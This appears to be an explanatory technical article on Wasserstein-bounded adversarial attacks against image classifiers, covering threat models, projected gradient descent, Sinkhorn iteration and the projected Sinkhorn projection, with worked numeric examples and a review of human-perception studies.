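# Wasserstein-bounded adversarial attacks on image classifiers and how better optimisation made them stronger

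## What is a Wasserstein-bounded attack?

A Wasserstein-bounded attack fools an image classifier by moving brightness from some pixels of an image to others. The attacker must keep the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered images within a set budget. This distance measures the amount of brightness moved times how far it travels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) introduced the attack in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. Their method solved one step of the problem only approximately and often used less than half of the budget, so classifiers looked far more robust than they were.

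Two papers made the attack much stronger. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) tightened the definition of the attack and changed the direction of its steps. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) replaced the approximate step with an exact one. Most of the gain came from better optimisation, so the optimisation needs some explaining first.

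### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image $x$ and searched for the smallest change $r$ that made the network assign a chosen wrong label to $x + r$, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The search succeeded on every image and network they tried, and the changes were hard to see.

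Random noise does far less damage than the search does. Szegedy and colleagues also added noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset until a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. On digits altered by the search, accuracy was 0%. An attack's strength therefore depends on how well its optimiser searches. The weakness has not gone away. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats it as a property of most convolutional networks, a standard design for image classifiers.

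If an attacker may repaint a 3 as an 8, a change in the classifier's label is not evidence of a flaw, so researchers first specify a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. In the Wasserstein attacks of 2019 and 2020, as is usual, any wrong label counts as success and the attacker has full access to the model. From here on, "threat model" means only the third part, the set of changed images the attacker may use.

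Usually this set is a ball, meaning all images within some distance $\epsilon$ (the radius) of the original. Most work measures that distance with an $\ell_p$ norm, a formula that turns the list of pixel changes into one number:

- In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, no single pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.
- In an $\ell_2$ ball, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes is at most $\epsilon$.
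- In an $\ell_1$ ball, the absolute pixel changes add up to at most $\epsilon$, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives 8/255, 0.5 and 12 as common radii for the three norms when pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

Researchers then report adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. For a given model, a lower figure means a stronger attack. The figure is easy to misread because it depends on both the attack and the model. Carlini and colleagues point out that computing the true worst case is usually intractable, so an evaluation can only approximate it. A weak attack misses adversarial examples, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

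A classifier's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, on images altered by one particular $\ell_1$ attack. At radius 12, the classifier kept 69.1% accuracy under that attack but only 7.9% under a set of several $\ell_1$ attacks.

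### Projected gradient descent

The attack that Maini and colleagues trained against was a version of projected gradient descent (PGD), which is also the basis of most Wasserstein attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard. They start from the model's loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label little probability. The attacker wants the image with the highest loss in the allowed set $B$, and PGD looks for it by repeating two operations:

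$$x^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{proj}_B\left(x^{(t)} + s^{(t)}\right), \qquad \operatorname{proj}_B(w) = \arg\min_{z \in B} \|w - z\|_2^2 .$$

The first operation is a step $s^{(t)}$. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, and moves the image to raise the loss. Near the original image, raw gradients tend to be too small to make progress, so attackers rescale them. The $\ell_\infty$ version keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same amount. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single step of this kind, called the fast gradient sign method. The $\ell_2$ version keeps the gradient's direction and fixes its length.

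A step may carry the image out of the allowed set. The second operation, the projection, brings it back to the nearest allowed point.

Projection onto the two most common balls, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$, takes a one-line formula. The $\ell_\infty$ rule applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker finds the nearest allowed image by clipping each change. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, a change of 0.05 becomes 0.03 and a change of −0.01 stays the same. An $\ell_2$ ball is round, so the nearest point lies on the straight line back to the centre. If the total change has length 1 and the radius is 0.5, the attacker halves every pixel change. An $\ell_1$ ball has corners, so projection takes slightly more work, but the attacker can still find the exact answer by sorting the changes by size.

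To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack. But the experiments behind the conjecture used $\ell_\infty$ balls, where the projection is exact and takes very little computation. They don't show how close PGD comes to the worst case when the projection is only approximate.

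### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats each pixel's brightness as an amount of mass. The distance between two images is the least total work needed to rearrange the mass of one into the other. The two images must have equal total mass, because moving mass neither creates nor destroys it.

Two tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns make this exact, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. The cost matrix $C$ is fixed in advance, and its entry $C_{ij}$ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. Wong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use the straight-line distance in pixels, so a move to the next pixel in the row costs 1 and a diagonal move costs about 1.41. The transport plan $\Pi$ is the unknown. Its entry $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount of mass that goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and the diagonal entries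 $\Pi_{ii}$ hold the mass that stays put, at no cost. The distance between an original image $x$ and a new image $z$ is then

$$W(x,z) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j .$$

Row $i$ of the plan lists the brightness that leaves pixel $i$ or stays there, so it must sum to the original brightness $x_i$. Column $j$ lists the brightness that ends up at pixel $j$, so it must sum to the new brightness $z_j$. The transport cost and the constraints are linear in the entries of $\Pi$, so minimising the cost is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with well-understood exact solvers.

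Take a row of three pixels with brightness (0.5, 0.5, 0), and suppose the attacker wants (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The obvious plan moves 0.25 from the second pixel to the third:

| | to pixel 1 | to pixel 2 | to pixel 3 | row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from pixel 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| from pixel 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| from pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| column sum | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Only one off-diagonal entry is nonzero, so the plan costs 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Other plans produce the same image at a higher cost. For example, the attacker could move 0.25 from the first pixel to the third, two pixels away, and refill the first pixel with 0.25 from the second, for a total cost of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. No plan costs less than 0.25, because the third pixel starts empty and must receive 0.25 from at least one pixel away. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.25.

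If each unit of mass is weighted by the distance it moves between pixels, the smallest possible total is the 1-Wasserstein distance. The more general $p$-Wasserstein distance weights each unit by the $p$-th power of that distance and takes the $p$-th root of the smallest total.

### The attack problem

With this distance in place of an $\ell_p$ norm, Wu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

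$$\max_{z \in [0,1]^n} \ \text{loss}(z, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad W(x,z) \le \delta = \epsilon \sum_i x_i ,$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The budget $\delta$ is the total transport cost that the attacker may run up. It grows with the total mass of the image, so the radius $\epsilon$ is an allowance per unit of mass. Wong and colleagues instead scale each image so that its mass is 1, after which $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ coincide.

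A radius of $\epsilon = 0.1$ lets the attacker move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, 5% by two pixels, or 1% by ten. For a digit whose pixel values add up to 100, that is enough to move the brightness of ten fully white pixels by one pixel. In the three-pixel row, the total mass is 1, so the change worked out above needs $\epsilon = 0.25$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker could reach (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) by moving 0.1 from the second pixel to the third, or (0.45, 0.5, 0.05) by moving 0.05 from the first to the third. In colour images, the attacks move mass only within each colour channel.

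Some work under the same name bounds the shift of a whole dataset's distribution rather than the mass moved within each image.

The difficulty is the size of the plan. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so its plan has 614,656 entries. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values and a plan with 9.4 million entries. Researchers commonly crop photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, to 224 by 224 pixels. A full plan at that size has about 22.7 billion entries and would take up some 90 gigabytes in single precision. An attacker can measure an $\ell_2$ distance by adding up squares, but even measuring a Wasserstein distance requires solving an optimisation problem over all the plan's entries.

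Projecting onto a Wasserstein ball is harder still. Clipping works for an $\ell_\infty$ ball because the limit on one pixel does not depend on the others. In a Wasserstein ball, the distance added by brightening a pixel depends on where the mass comes from, which depends on how much mass every other pixel gains or loses. The nearest allowed image has no simple formula, and PGD has to compute a new projection after every step.

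### Entropic regularisation and the Sinkhorn iteration

Researchers in machine learning already had a faster way to estimate the distance itself. In *Sinkhorn Distances*, Cuturi (2013) noted that the running time of general exact solvers grows at least as fast as $n^3 \log n$, so that a single pair of histograms with a few hundred entries could take more than a few seconds. His remedy was to solve a slightly different problem:

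$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0} \ \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} \log \Pi_{ij} ,$$

with the same row and column sums as before. The added term is entropic regularisation. It is smaller when the plan spreads mass over many routes, and the weight $\gamma$ sets how much that counts against transport cost. The original problem always has an optimal plan with at most $2n - 1$ nonzero entries. The regularised one has a single optimal plan, and that plan uses every route between a pixel that holds mass and a pixel that needs some.

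What makes the new problem easy is the form of its solution. Give each row sum and each column sum a Lagrange multiplier, a price for violating that constraint, and set the derivative with respect to $\Pi_{ij}$ to zero. The logarithm of $\Pi_{ij}$ then equals $-C_{ij}/\gamma$ plus one term that depends only on the row and one that depends only on the column. Hence

$$\Pi_{ij} = u_i \, K_{ij} \, v_j, \qquad K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\gamma} .$$

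The matrix $K$ follows directly from the costs. Instead of $n^2$ unknown entries there are $n$ row factors $u_i$ and $n$ column factors $v_j$.

The Sinkhorn iteration finds these factors by alternate rescaling. It multiplies each row by whatever number gives the row its required sum. This disturbs the columns, so it rescales each column to its required sum, which disturbs the rows a little, and so on until both sets of sums hold:

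$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i}{\sum_j K_{ij} v_j}, \qquad v_j \leftarrow \frac{z_j}{\sum_i K_{ij} u_i} .$$

On the three-pixel row this settles quickly. The third pixel starts empty, so its row drops out. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the remaining rows of $K$ are (1, 0.135, 0.018) and (0.135, 1, 0.135). After one rescaling of the rows and one of the columns, the column sums are right and the row sums are 0.510 and 0.490, against a target of 0.5 each. Further rounds close the gap and lead to this plan:

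| | to pixel 1 | to pixel 2 | to pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from pixel 1 | 0.440 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| from pixel 2 | 0.060 | 0.220 | 0.220 |

The sums are correct, but the plan is inefficient. It swaps mass between the first two pixels for no benefit, and its transport cost is about 0.37 when 0.25 would be enough. A smaller $\gamma$ removes most of this excess, and at $\gamma = 0.1$ the transport cost is 0.25005. But reducing $\gamma$ also causes numerical problems, because the entries of $K$ for distant pixels shrink exponentially and a computer eventually rounds them to zero.

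The method is fast because each round needs only matrix-vector multiplications, which graphics processors do well. Cuturi measured speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over exact solvers. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet, 2017) later proved that the method approximates the true distance in time nearly proportional to $n^2$, the number of entries in the cost matrix.

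On pairs of MNIST digits, Cuturi's regularised distances stayed about 10% above the exact ones even with weak regularisation. He did not consider this a problem, because he wanted to classify digits by similarity and the regularised distance did that better than the exact one. The overestimate matters more to an attacker with a fixed budget, because it wastes part of that budget.

The ordinary iteration also needs both images in advance, because $x$ supplies the row sums and $z$ the column sums. In the projection step of PGD, the attacker has only $x$ and an image that the last step pushed out of the ball, and must find both $z$ and the plan. Wong and colleagues extended the iteration to find both and called the result projected Sinkhorn.

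## Why measure image changes by transport cost?

Wasserstein attacks take far more computation than $\ell_p$ attacks, but researchers accepted this because $\ell_p$ norms are a poor guide to how similar two images look. An $\ell_p$ norm compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position, so it doesn't measure how far brightness has moved. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation or translation can be large in $\ell_p$ norm but almost invisible, and that a change that is small in $\ell_p$ norm, such as the removal of an important edge, can be obvious.

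Transport cost should fix the first failure, because moving brightness a short distance adds little to it. The idea is older than adversarial examples. Hu and colleagues trace it to a 1989 paper by Peleg, Werman and Rom on image resolution.

### A six-pixel example

Wong and colleagues open their paper with a drawing of a six-pixel image and two altered versions, one shifted and one greyed. We can make the same comparison numerically with a strip of three white and three black pixels, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

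Shifting the strip one pixel to the right gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Two pixels have changed between 0 and 1, so the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 1, the maximum. But each of the three units of brightness has moved only one pixel, so the total transport cost is 3, or 1 per unit of brightness.

Setting every pixel to 0.5 instead changes no pixel by more than 0.5, so the $\ell_\infty$ distance is half as large. The transport cost is higher, though, because half of the brightness has to move to the other side of the strip. Moving 1.5 units by three pixels costs 4.5, or 1.5 per unit of the strip's total mass.

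A formula that Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, use for one-dimensional images confirms that no cheaper plan exists:

$$W(x,z) = \sum_{i} \Big| \sum_{j \le i} x_j - \sum_{j \le i} z_j \Big| .$$

Each term is the net mass that must cross the boundary just after pixel $i$. For the shift, the terms are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, which sum to 3. For the greying, they are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0, which sum to 4.5.

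| Change to (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | Wasserstein, per unit of mass | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shift by one pixel | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| shift by two pixels | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| grey, all pixels 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 3 |

The shifted strip still shows a white bar and the grey one shows nothing, so most people would call the greying the bigger change. It is also bigger in Wasserstein distance, but not in $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$. The example slightly overstates the advantage of the Wasserstein distance, because the $\ell_1$ norm also ranks the one-pixel shift below the greying. And a two-pixel shift leaves the white bar just as visible but has a larger Wasserstein distance than the greying.

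### Translation, rotation and blur

Hu and colleagues applied ordinary changes to every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaged the resulting distances. The two distances use different scales, so only the growth within a cell is informative:

| Change | $\ell_2$ distance | 1-Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shift by 5%, 10%, 20% of the width | 5.2, 8.1, 10.3 | 1.0, 2.2, 4.2 |
| MNIST, rotation by 5°, 10°, 20° | 3.7, 5.4, 7.8 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 |
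| MNIST, blur 3, 5, 7 pixels wide | 3.2, 5.5, 6.5 | 0.3, 1.0, 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, shift by 5%, 10%, 20% of the width | 41.0, 61.6, 82.6 | 1.0, 2.0, 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation by 5°, 10°, 20° | 38.4, 54.8, 71.4 | 0.8, 1.6, 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, blur 3, 5, 7 pixels wide | 14.8, 25.4, 31.3 | 0.8, 1.6, 2.2 |

When the shift of an MNIST digit grows fourfold, the Wasserstein distance also grows about fourfold, while the $\ell_2$ distance only doubles. Rotations show a similar but weaker pattern. The pattern is harder to judge for blur, because a blur one pixel wide leaves the image unchanged, so the blur width is not proportional to the size of the change.

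The $\ell_2$ distance stops growing once a shifted shape no longer overlaps its old position. If a single white pixel moves across a black background, for example, the $\ell_2$ distance is 1.41 whether it moves by one pixel or by ten. The Wasserstein distance keeps growing, because any transport plan that moves the average position of the brightness by $t$ pixels has a cost of at least $t$ per unit of mass. A plain shift has exactly that cost, provided nothing leaves the frame. The measured costs are somewhat below the nominal shifts (5%, 10% and 20% of an MNIST image's width are 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6 pixels), but they rise at nearly the same rate.

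The table also shows that Wong and colleagues' Wasserstein ball for CIFAR-10 is too small for the typical shift, rotation or blur that motivated the threat model. Their headline radius is 0.1, while the smallest CIFAR-10 average in the table is 0.8. They also save time by letting mass travel only within a small window around each pixel. Hu and colleagues point out that a 5-by-5 window rules out shifts of more than two pixels at any radius.

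The drawback of raising the radius is that it also allows changes that would scramble fine detail. At radius 1, the attacker can shift the whole image by one pixel, but can also move each bit of brightness one pixel in its own direction.

### How Wasserstein and ℓ1 balls fit together

A Wasserstein ball always lies inside an $\ell_1$ ball. Suppose two images each have mass 1 and every move between different pixels costs at least 1, as it does with straight-line distance. Levine and Feizi prove that if the Wasserstein distance between the images is at most $\rho/2$, then their $\ell_1$ distance is at most $\rho$.

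The proof looks only at the mass that moves. Each unit of it subtracts 1 from one pixel and adds 1 to another, so it adds at most 2 to the $\ell_1$ distance. It also costs at least 1. With the cheapest plan $\Pi$, this gives

$$\|x - z\|_1 \;\le\; 2 \sum_{i \ne j} \Pi_{ij} \;\le\; 2 \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \;=\; 2\,W(x,z) .$$

The factor of 2 cannot be improved. If all the mass sits in one pixel and half of it moves to an adjacent pixel, the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 and the $\ell_1$ distance is 1.

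A small $\ell_1$ distance does not guarantee a small Wasserstein distance, because mass may travel far. Moving 5% of an image's mass from one pixel to another gives an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.1, however far apart the pixels are. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05 if the pixels are neighbours and 1.9 if they are at opposite corners of an MNIST image, about 38 pixels apart. So the Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ is the part of the $\ell_1$ ball of radius $2\epsilon$ that an attacker can reach without moving much mass far.

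This makes it possible to compare radii across the two threat models. A CIFAR-10 photograph whose 3,072 values average 0.5 has a mass of 1,536. One of the radii Wu and colleagues use on CIFAR-10 is 0.005, which gives a budget of about 7.7 for this photograph. The attacked image stays within an $\ell_1$ distance of about 15 from the original, not far from the common $\ell_1$ radius of 12. At radius 0.1 the same bound is 307, so the attacker may have far more freedom than in standard $\ell_1$ attacks.

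### Attacks that rotate, shift or deform the image

An attacker could cover rotations and shifts by simply rotating and shifting the image. Wong and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found that such changes are sometimes enough to fool a classifier. This attack has three unknowns, an angle and two shifts, and the attacker can try many combinations without any projection. Deformation attacks, such as the one in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), are more flexible and give each pixel its own small displacement.

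Unlike a deformation, a transport plan can split the brightness of one pixel and send the parts in different directions. But it must keep the total brightness the same, which rules out some simple deformations. Stretching a white pen stroke makes more pixels white and so raises the total, which means a slightly stretched digit can lie outside every Wasserstein ball around the original. So can a slightly dimmer copy.

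Hu and colleagues place these threat models on a spectrum. Rotations and translations are a narrow set, and a developer can defend against them by adding rotated and shifted copies to the training data. A Wasserstein ball is a broad set that is harder to defend, but the developer does not have to know in advance which changes will occur. (Whether training against it helps with natural changes is a separate, empirical question.)

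Between the two, Hu and colleagues suggest a Wasserstein ball with a limit on how much the movement varies. If $p_i$ is the position of pixel $i$ and the image has mass 1, they would bound

$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} \|p_j - p_i\|^2 - \Big\| \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} (p_j - p_i) \Big\|^2 .$$

This is the variance of the displacement. It is zero when all the mass moves the same way, as in a pure shift, and large when mass from neighbouring pixels moves in opposite directions. The constraint is not convex, so it does not fit easily into the existing algorithms, and it was left untested. It also seems better suited to shifts than to rotations, since opposite sides of a rotating image move in opposite directions, which adds to the variance.

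One clear advantage of deformation attacks is that researchers have tested them on people. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, 93 online participants saw an original and its attacked version side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the attacked image 47% of the time; 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. For a later attack, *SSTA* (2023) reports that more than 20 participants, with up to 100 seconds per image, judged 89% of the attacked images to be the same as the original.

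### Cheap changes that are easy to see

Levine and Feizi explain the intuition behind the Wasserstein threat model as being that moving brightness a short distance is less noticeable than moving the same amount further. That may well be true on average, but a short move can still be conspicuous. In a uniform mid-grey area, an attacker can move all of one pixel's brightness to its neighbour, leaving a black pixel next to a white one. In a colour image, the transport cost of this change is 0.5 per channel, or 1.5 in total, so the budget of 7.7 from the CIFAR-10 example allows five such pairs. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, by contrast, no pixel value can change by more than about 3% of the full range.

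$\ell_1$ attacks have the same weakness, and a recent experiment suggests a remedy. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports tests on ImageNet photographs with a cap on large single-pixel changes. The capped attacks remained highly effective, and their images were closer to the originals than those from uncapped attacks under learned perceptual distances, which compare images through the internal features of a neural network. The experiment did not involve human viewers, and nobody seems to have repeated it for Wasserstein attacks.

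### Tests on people

No published study appears to have tested whether people notice the changes a Wasserstein attack makes to an image. The existing evidence concerns $\ell_p$ norms and other uses of the Wasserstein distance.

A threat model sets one distance limit for all kinds of change, so equal distances need to mean roughly equal visibility. There is fairly strong evidence that this isn't true of $\ell_p$ distances. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a small test with four attacks that had the same pixel budget. Ten participants each saw 40 attacked images, were told that half of them were altered, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and only about 30% from each of the remaining two.

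Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested the assumption more directly. Participants started from an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and strengthened one kind of change, step by step, until they could just notice it. If a distance matched perception, its value at that point would be the same for every kind of change. The analysis covers the 42 participants who passed all the attention checks. The median participant noticed a change to 288 red values at strength 62 when the values were scattered across the cat photograph, and at strength 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. No pixel $p$-norm can capture this difference, because a $p$-norm does not depend on where the changed pixels are.

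Sen and colleagues also rejected the earth mover's distance, but the formula they give treats the two images as histograms on a line, so it does not measure the movement of brightness across the image. None of their ten kinds of change moved or deformed anything either, so the result provides little evidence about the case in which transport cost should do best. Among the distances they tested, the pixel 3-norm came closest to the human data.

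Studies outside adversarial robustness are more favourable to the Wasserstein distance, though they apply it to something other than raw brightness. The best-known older use is image retrieval, or finding pictures that resemble a given one. Around 2000, Rubner and colleagues summarised each image as a short weighted list of its common features and measured the cost of turning one list into another. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to textures and compared it with people's judgements of whether two images looked the same. Its rank correlation with those judgements was 0.50, compared with 0.39 for PSNR, a standard measure computed from squared pixel differences, and 0.63 and 0.65 for two learned distances, LPIPS and DISTS.

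Ballé, Versari and colleagues (2024), in *Good, Cheap, and Fast*, got a stronger result with Wasserstein distortion. They asked people which of two compressed images looked more like the original. Wasserstein distortion correctly predicted 73% of 16,659 choices, against 70% for LPIPS and 61% for PSNR. It compares the mean and spread of neural-network features in small regions of the compressed image and the original, so the individual blades in a patch of grass can change without adding much to the measured distortion. Attacks that move brightness between pixels use a much cruder distance.

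The choice of what to transport seems to matter a good deal. *RSRCC* (2026) reports a test that measured distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each image. Annotators checked, for 100 aerial or satellite images, whether the five nearest matches included the right class. The matches included it 84% of the time with the Wasserstein distance, compared with 93% with $\ell_1$ and 94% with $\ell_2$.

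Learned distances are an alternative to both $\ell_p$ norms and transport cost. In a user study reported in *UniSlider* (2026), people judged which of two edits had changed a picture more, and two learned distances, DreamSim and TPIPS, matched their judgements best. Pixel-by-pixel error did clearly worse. But developers train such distances on judgements of which of two images is closer to a third, not how much closer it is. This training doesn't guarantee that a distance twice as large looks like twice the change, so an attacker using one would still have to test with human viewers to decide where to set the radius.

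## How did the first attack work?

A Wasserstein-bounded attack that uses projected gradient descent (PGD) has to project the image onto a Wasserstein ball after every step. Wong and colleagues built the first attack around a fast approximation to that projection. It works like ordinary Sinkhorn iteration, but has to find the projected image as well as the transport plan.

### The exact projection

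Let $x$ be the original image, scaled so that its mass is 1, and let $w$ be the image after a gradient step. The attacker needs the image $z$ that lies closest to $w$ among all those that an affordable plan can produce from $x$:

$$\min_{z,\ \Pi \ge 0} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j, \quad \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \le \epsilon .$$

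The row and column sums are the same as in the definition of the distance, but here $z$ is unknown and the transport cost has become a constraint.

Each projection is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. General solvers exist, but the transport plan is very large, and PGD may need hundreds of projections per image. Wu (2020) rules out general solvers at larger scales for this reason in *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*.

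A more technical problem is that the plan does not appear in the objective, so many plans can be equally good for the same $z$. Entropic regularisation makes the plan unique and, as in Cuturi's problem, gives the solution a convenient form.

### From $n^2$ unknowns to $2n + 1$

Wong and colleagues add the entropy term and keep the constraints as they were:

$$\min_{z,\ \Pi \ge 0} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - z\|_2^2 + \gamma \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} \log \Pi_{ij} .$$

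(They actually put a weight $\lambda = 1/\gamma$ on the squared distance and none on the entropy, which has the same solution.)

Now give each row sum a Lagrange multiplier $\alpha_i$, each column sum a multiplier $\beta_j$, and the budget a multiplier $\psi \ge 0$. With the objective divided by $\gamma$, setting the derivatives with respect to $\Pi_{ij}$ and $z_j$ to zero gives

$$\Pi_{ij} = e^{\alpha_i} \, e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1} \, e^{\beta_j}, \qquad z_j = w_j - \gamma \beta_j .$$

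The first equation has the Sinkhorn form, a row factor times a fixed function of the cost times a column factor, except that the cost is multiplied by $\psi$ instead of the usual $1/\gamma$. Here $\psi$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. The attacker doesn't know it in advance and has to find the value that keeps the plan within the budget.

The second equation recovers the image. Once the attacker knows $\beta$, the projected image follows by one subtraction per pixel.

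Substituting both equations back into the problem produces the dual, a maximisation over the multipliers alone:

$$\max_{\alpha,\ \beta,\ \psi \ge 0} \ -\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 - \psi \epsilon + \sum_i \alpha_i x_i + \sum_j \beta_j w_j - \sum_{i,j} e^{\alpha_i} e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1} e^{\beta_j} .$$

For an MNIST digit, the dual has 1,569 unknowns, compared with 615,440 in the original problem. The dual objective is also concave, so an algorithm that climbs it cannot get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one. Projected Sinkhorn climbs it by repeatedly updating $\alpha$, then $\beta$, then $\psi$, each time holding the other two fixed.

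### The three updates

**Rows.** The derivative of the dual with respect to $\alpha_i$ is the required row sum minus the current one. Setting it to zero gives

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \log x_i - \log \sum_j e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1} e^{\beta_j} .$$

This is the row rescaling from the ordinary Sinkhorn iteration, written in logarithms.

**Columns.** The ordinary iteration rescales each column to a known target. Here the target $z_j$ itself depends on $\beta_j$. Let $s_j = \sum_i e^{\alpha_i} e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1}$ be the column sum before the column factor applies. The column sum and the new pixel value agree when

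$$s_j \, e^{\beta_j} = w_j - \gamma \beta_j .$$

The left side rises with $\beta_j$ and the right side falls in a straight line, so they cross exactly once. An unknown that appears both in an exponent and outside it has no solution in elementary functions, but the Lambert function $L$, defined by $L(y)\,e^{L(y)} = y$, handles this case:

$$\beta_j \leftarrow \frac{w_j}{\gamma} - L\!\left(\frac{s_j}{\gamma} \, e^{w_j/\gamma}\right) .$$

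The straight-line term comes from the squared distance in the objective, which is there because the attack looks for the nearest image instead of working with a given one. Each pixel has its own equation, and a graphics processor can solve them all in parallel, but it has to evaluate the Lambert function by repeated approximation. Wu and colleagues found that this evaluation took 26% of the time in each round on MNIST, 28% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on ImageNet.

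**Budget.** The derivative with respect to $\psi$ is the cost of the current plan minus $\epsilon$. No formula gives the value of $\psi$ at which this is zero, so the algorithm takes one step of Newton's method, which divides the error by the rate at which it changes:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \frac{\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} - \epsilon}{\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij}^2} .$$

If the plan is over budget, the algorithm raises the penalty on movement, so long moves become rarer in the next round. If the plan is under budget, the algorithm lowers the penalty, but never below zero.

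Wong and colleagues stop the rounds when the dual objective changes by at most $10^{-4}$ plus $10^{-4}$ times its value. With their settings, Wu and colleagues counted 33 rounds per projection on CIFAR-10 and between 80 and 92 on MNIST.

The derivation works for any table of non-negative transport costs, not only those based on straight-line distance. The code includes a function that builds such a table for a general $p$-Wasserstein distance.

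### The output on three pixels

Take the three-pixel row again, with $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and a budget of $\epsilon = 0.1$. Suppose the gradient step produces $w = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$. This image is outside the ball, because turning $x$ into $w$ means moving 0.3 from the second pixel to the third, a Wasserstein distance of 0.3. The nearest image inside the ball is $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$.

With $\gamma = 0.5$, projected Sinkhorn converges to $\beta = (-0.03, -0.47, 0.49)$ and $\psi = 3.06$. At that price, every extra pixel of distance multiplies a plan entry by $e^{-3.06}$, or about 0.047. The resulting plan is

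| | to pixel 1 | to pixel 2 | to pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from pixel 1 | 0.484 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| from pixel 2 | 0.030 | 0.418 | 0.051 |
| column sum | 0.514 | 0.433 | 0.053 |

The column sums are the projected image, and the recovery formula gives the same numbers. For the third pixel, it gives $0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.494 = 0.053$.

The output $z$ is inside the ball for any $\gamma$. The plan's row sums are $x$, its column sums are $z$, and its cost is at most $\epsilon$. The Wasserstein distance from $x$ to $z$ is the minimum cost over all plans with those sums, so it is also at most $\epsilon$. An attacker can therefore use a large $\gamma$ without leaving the ball.

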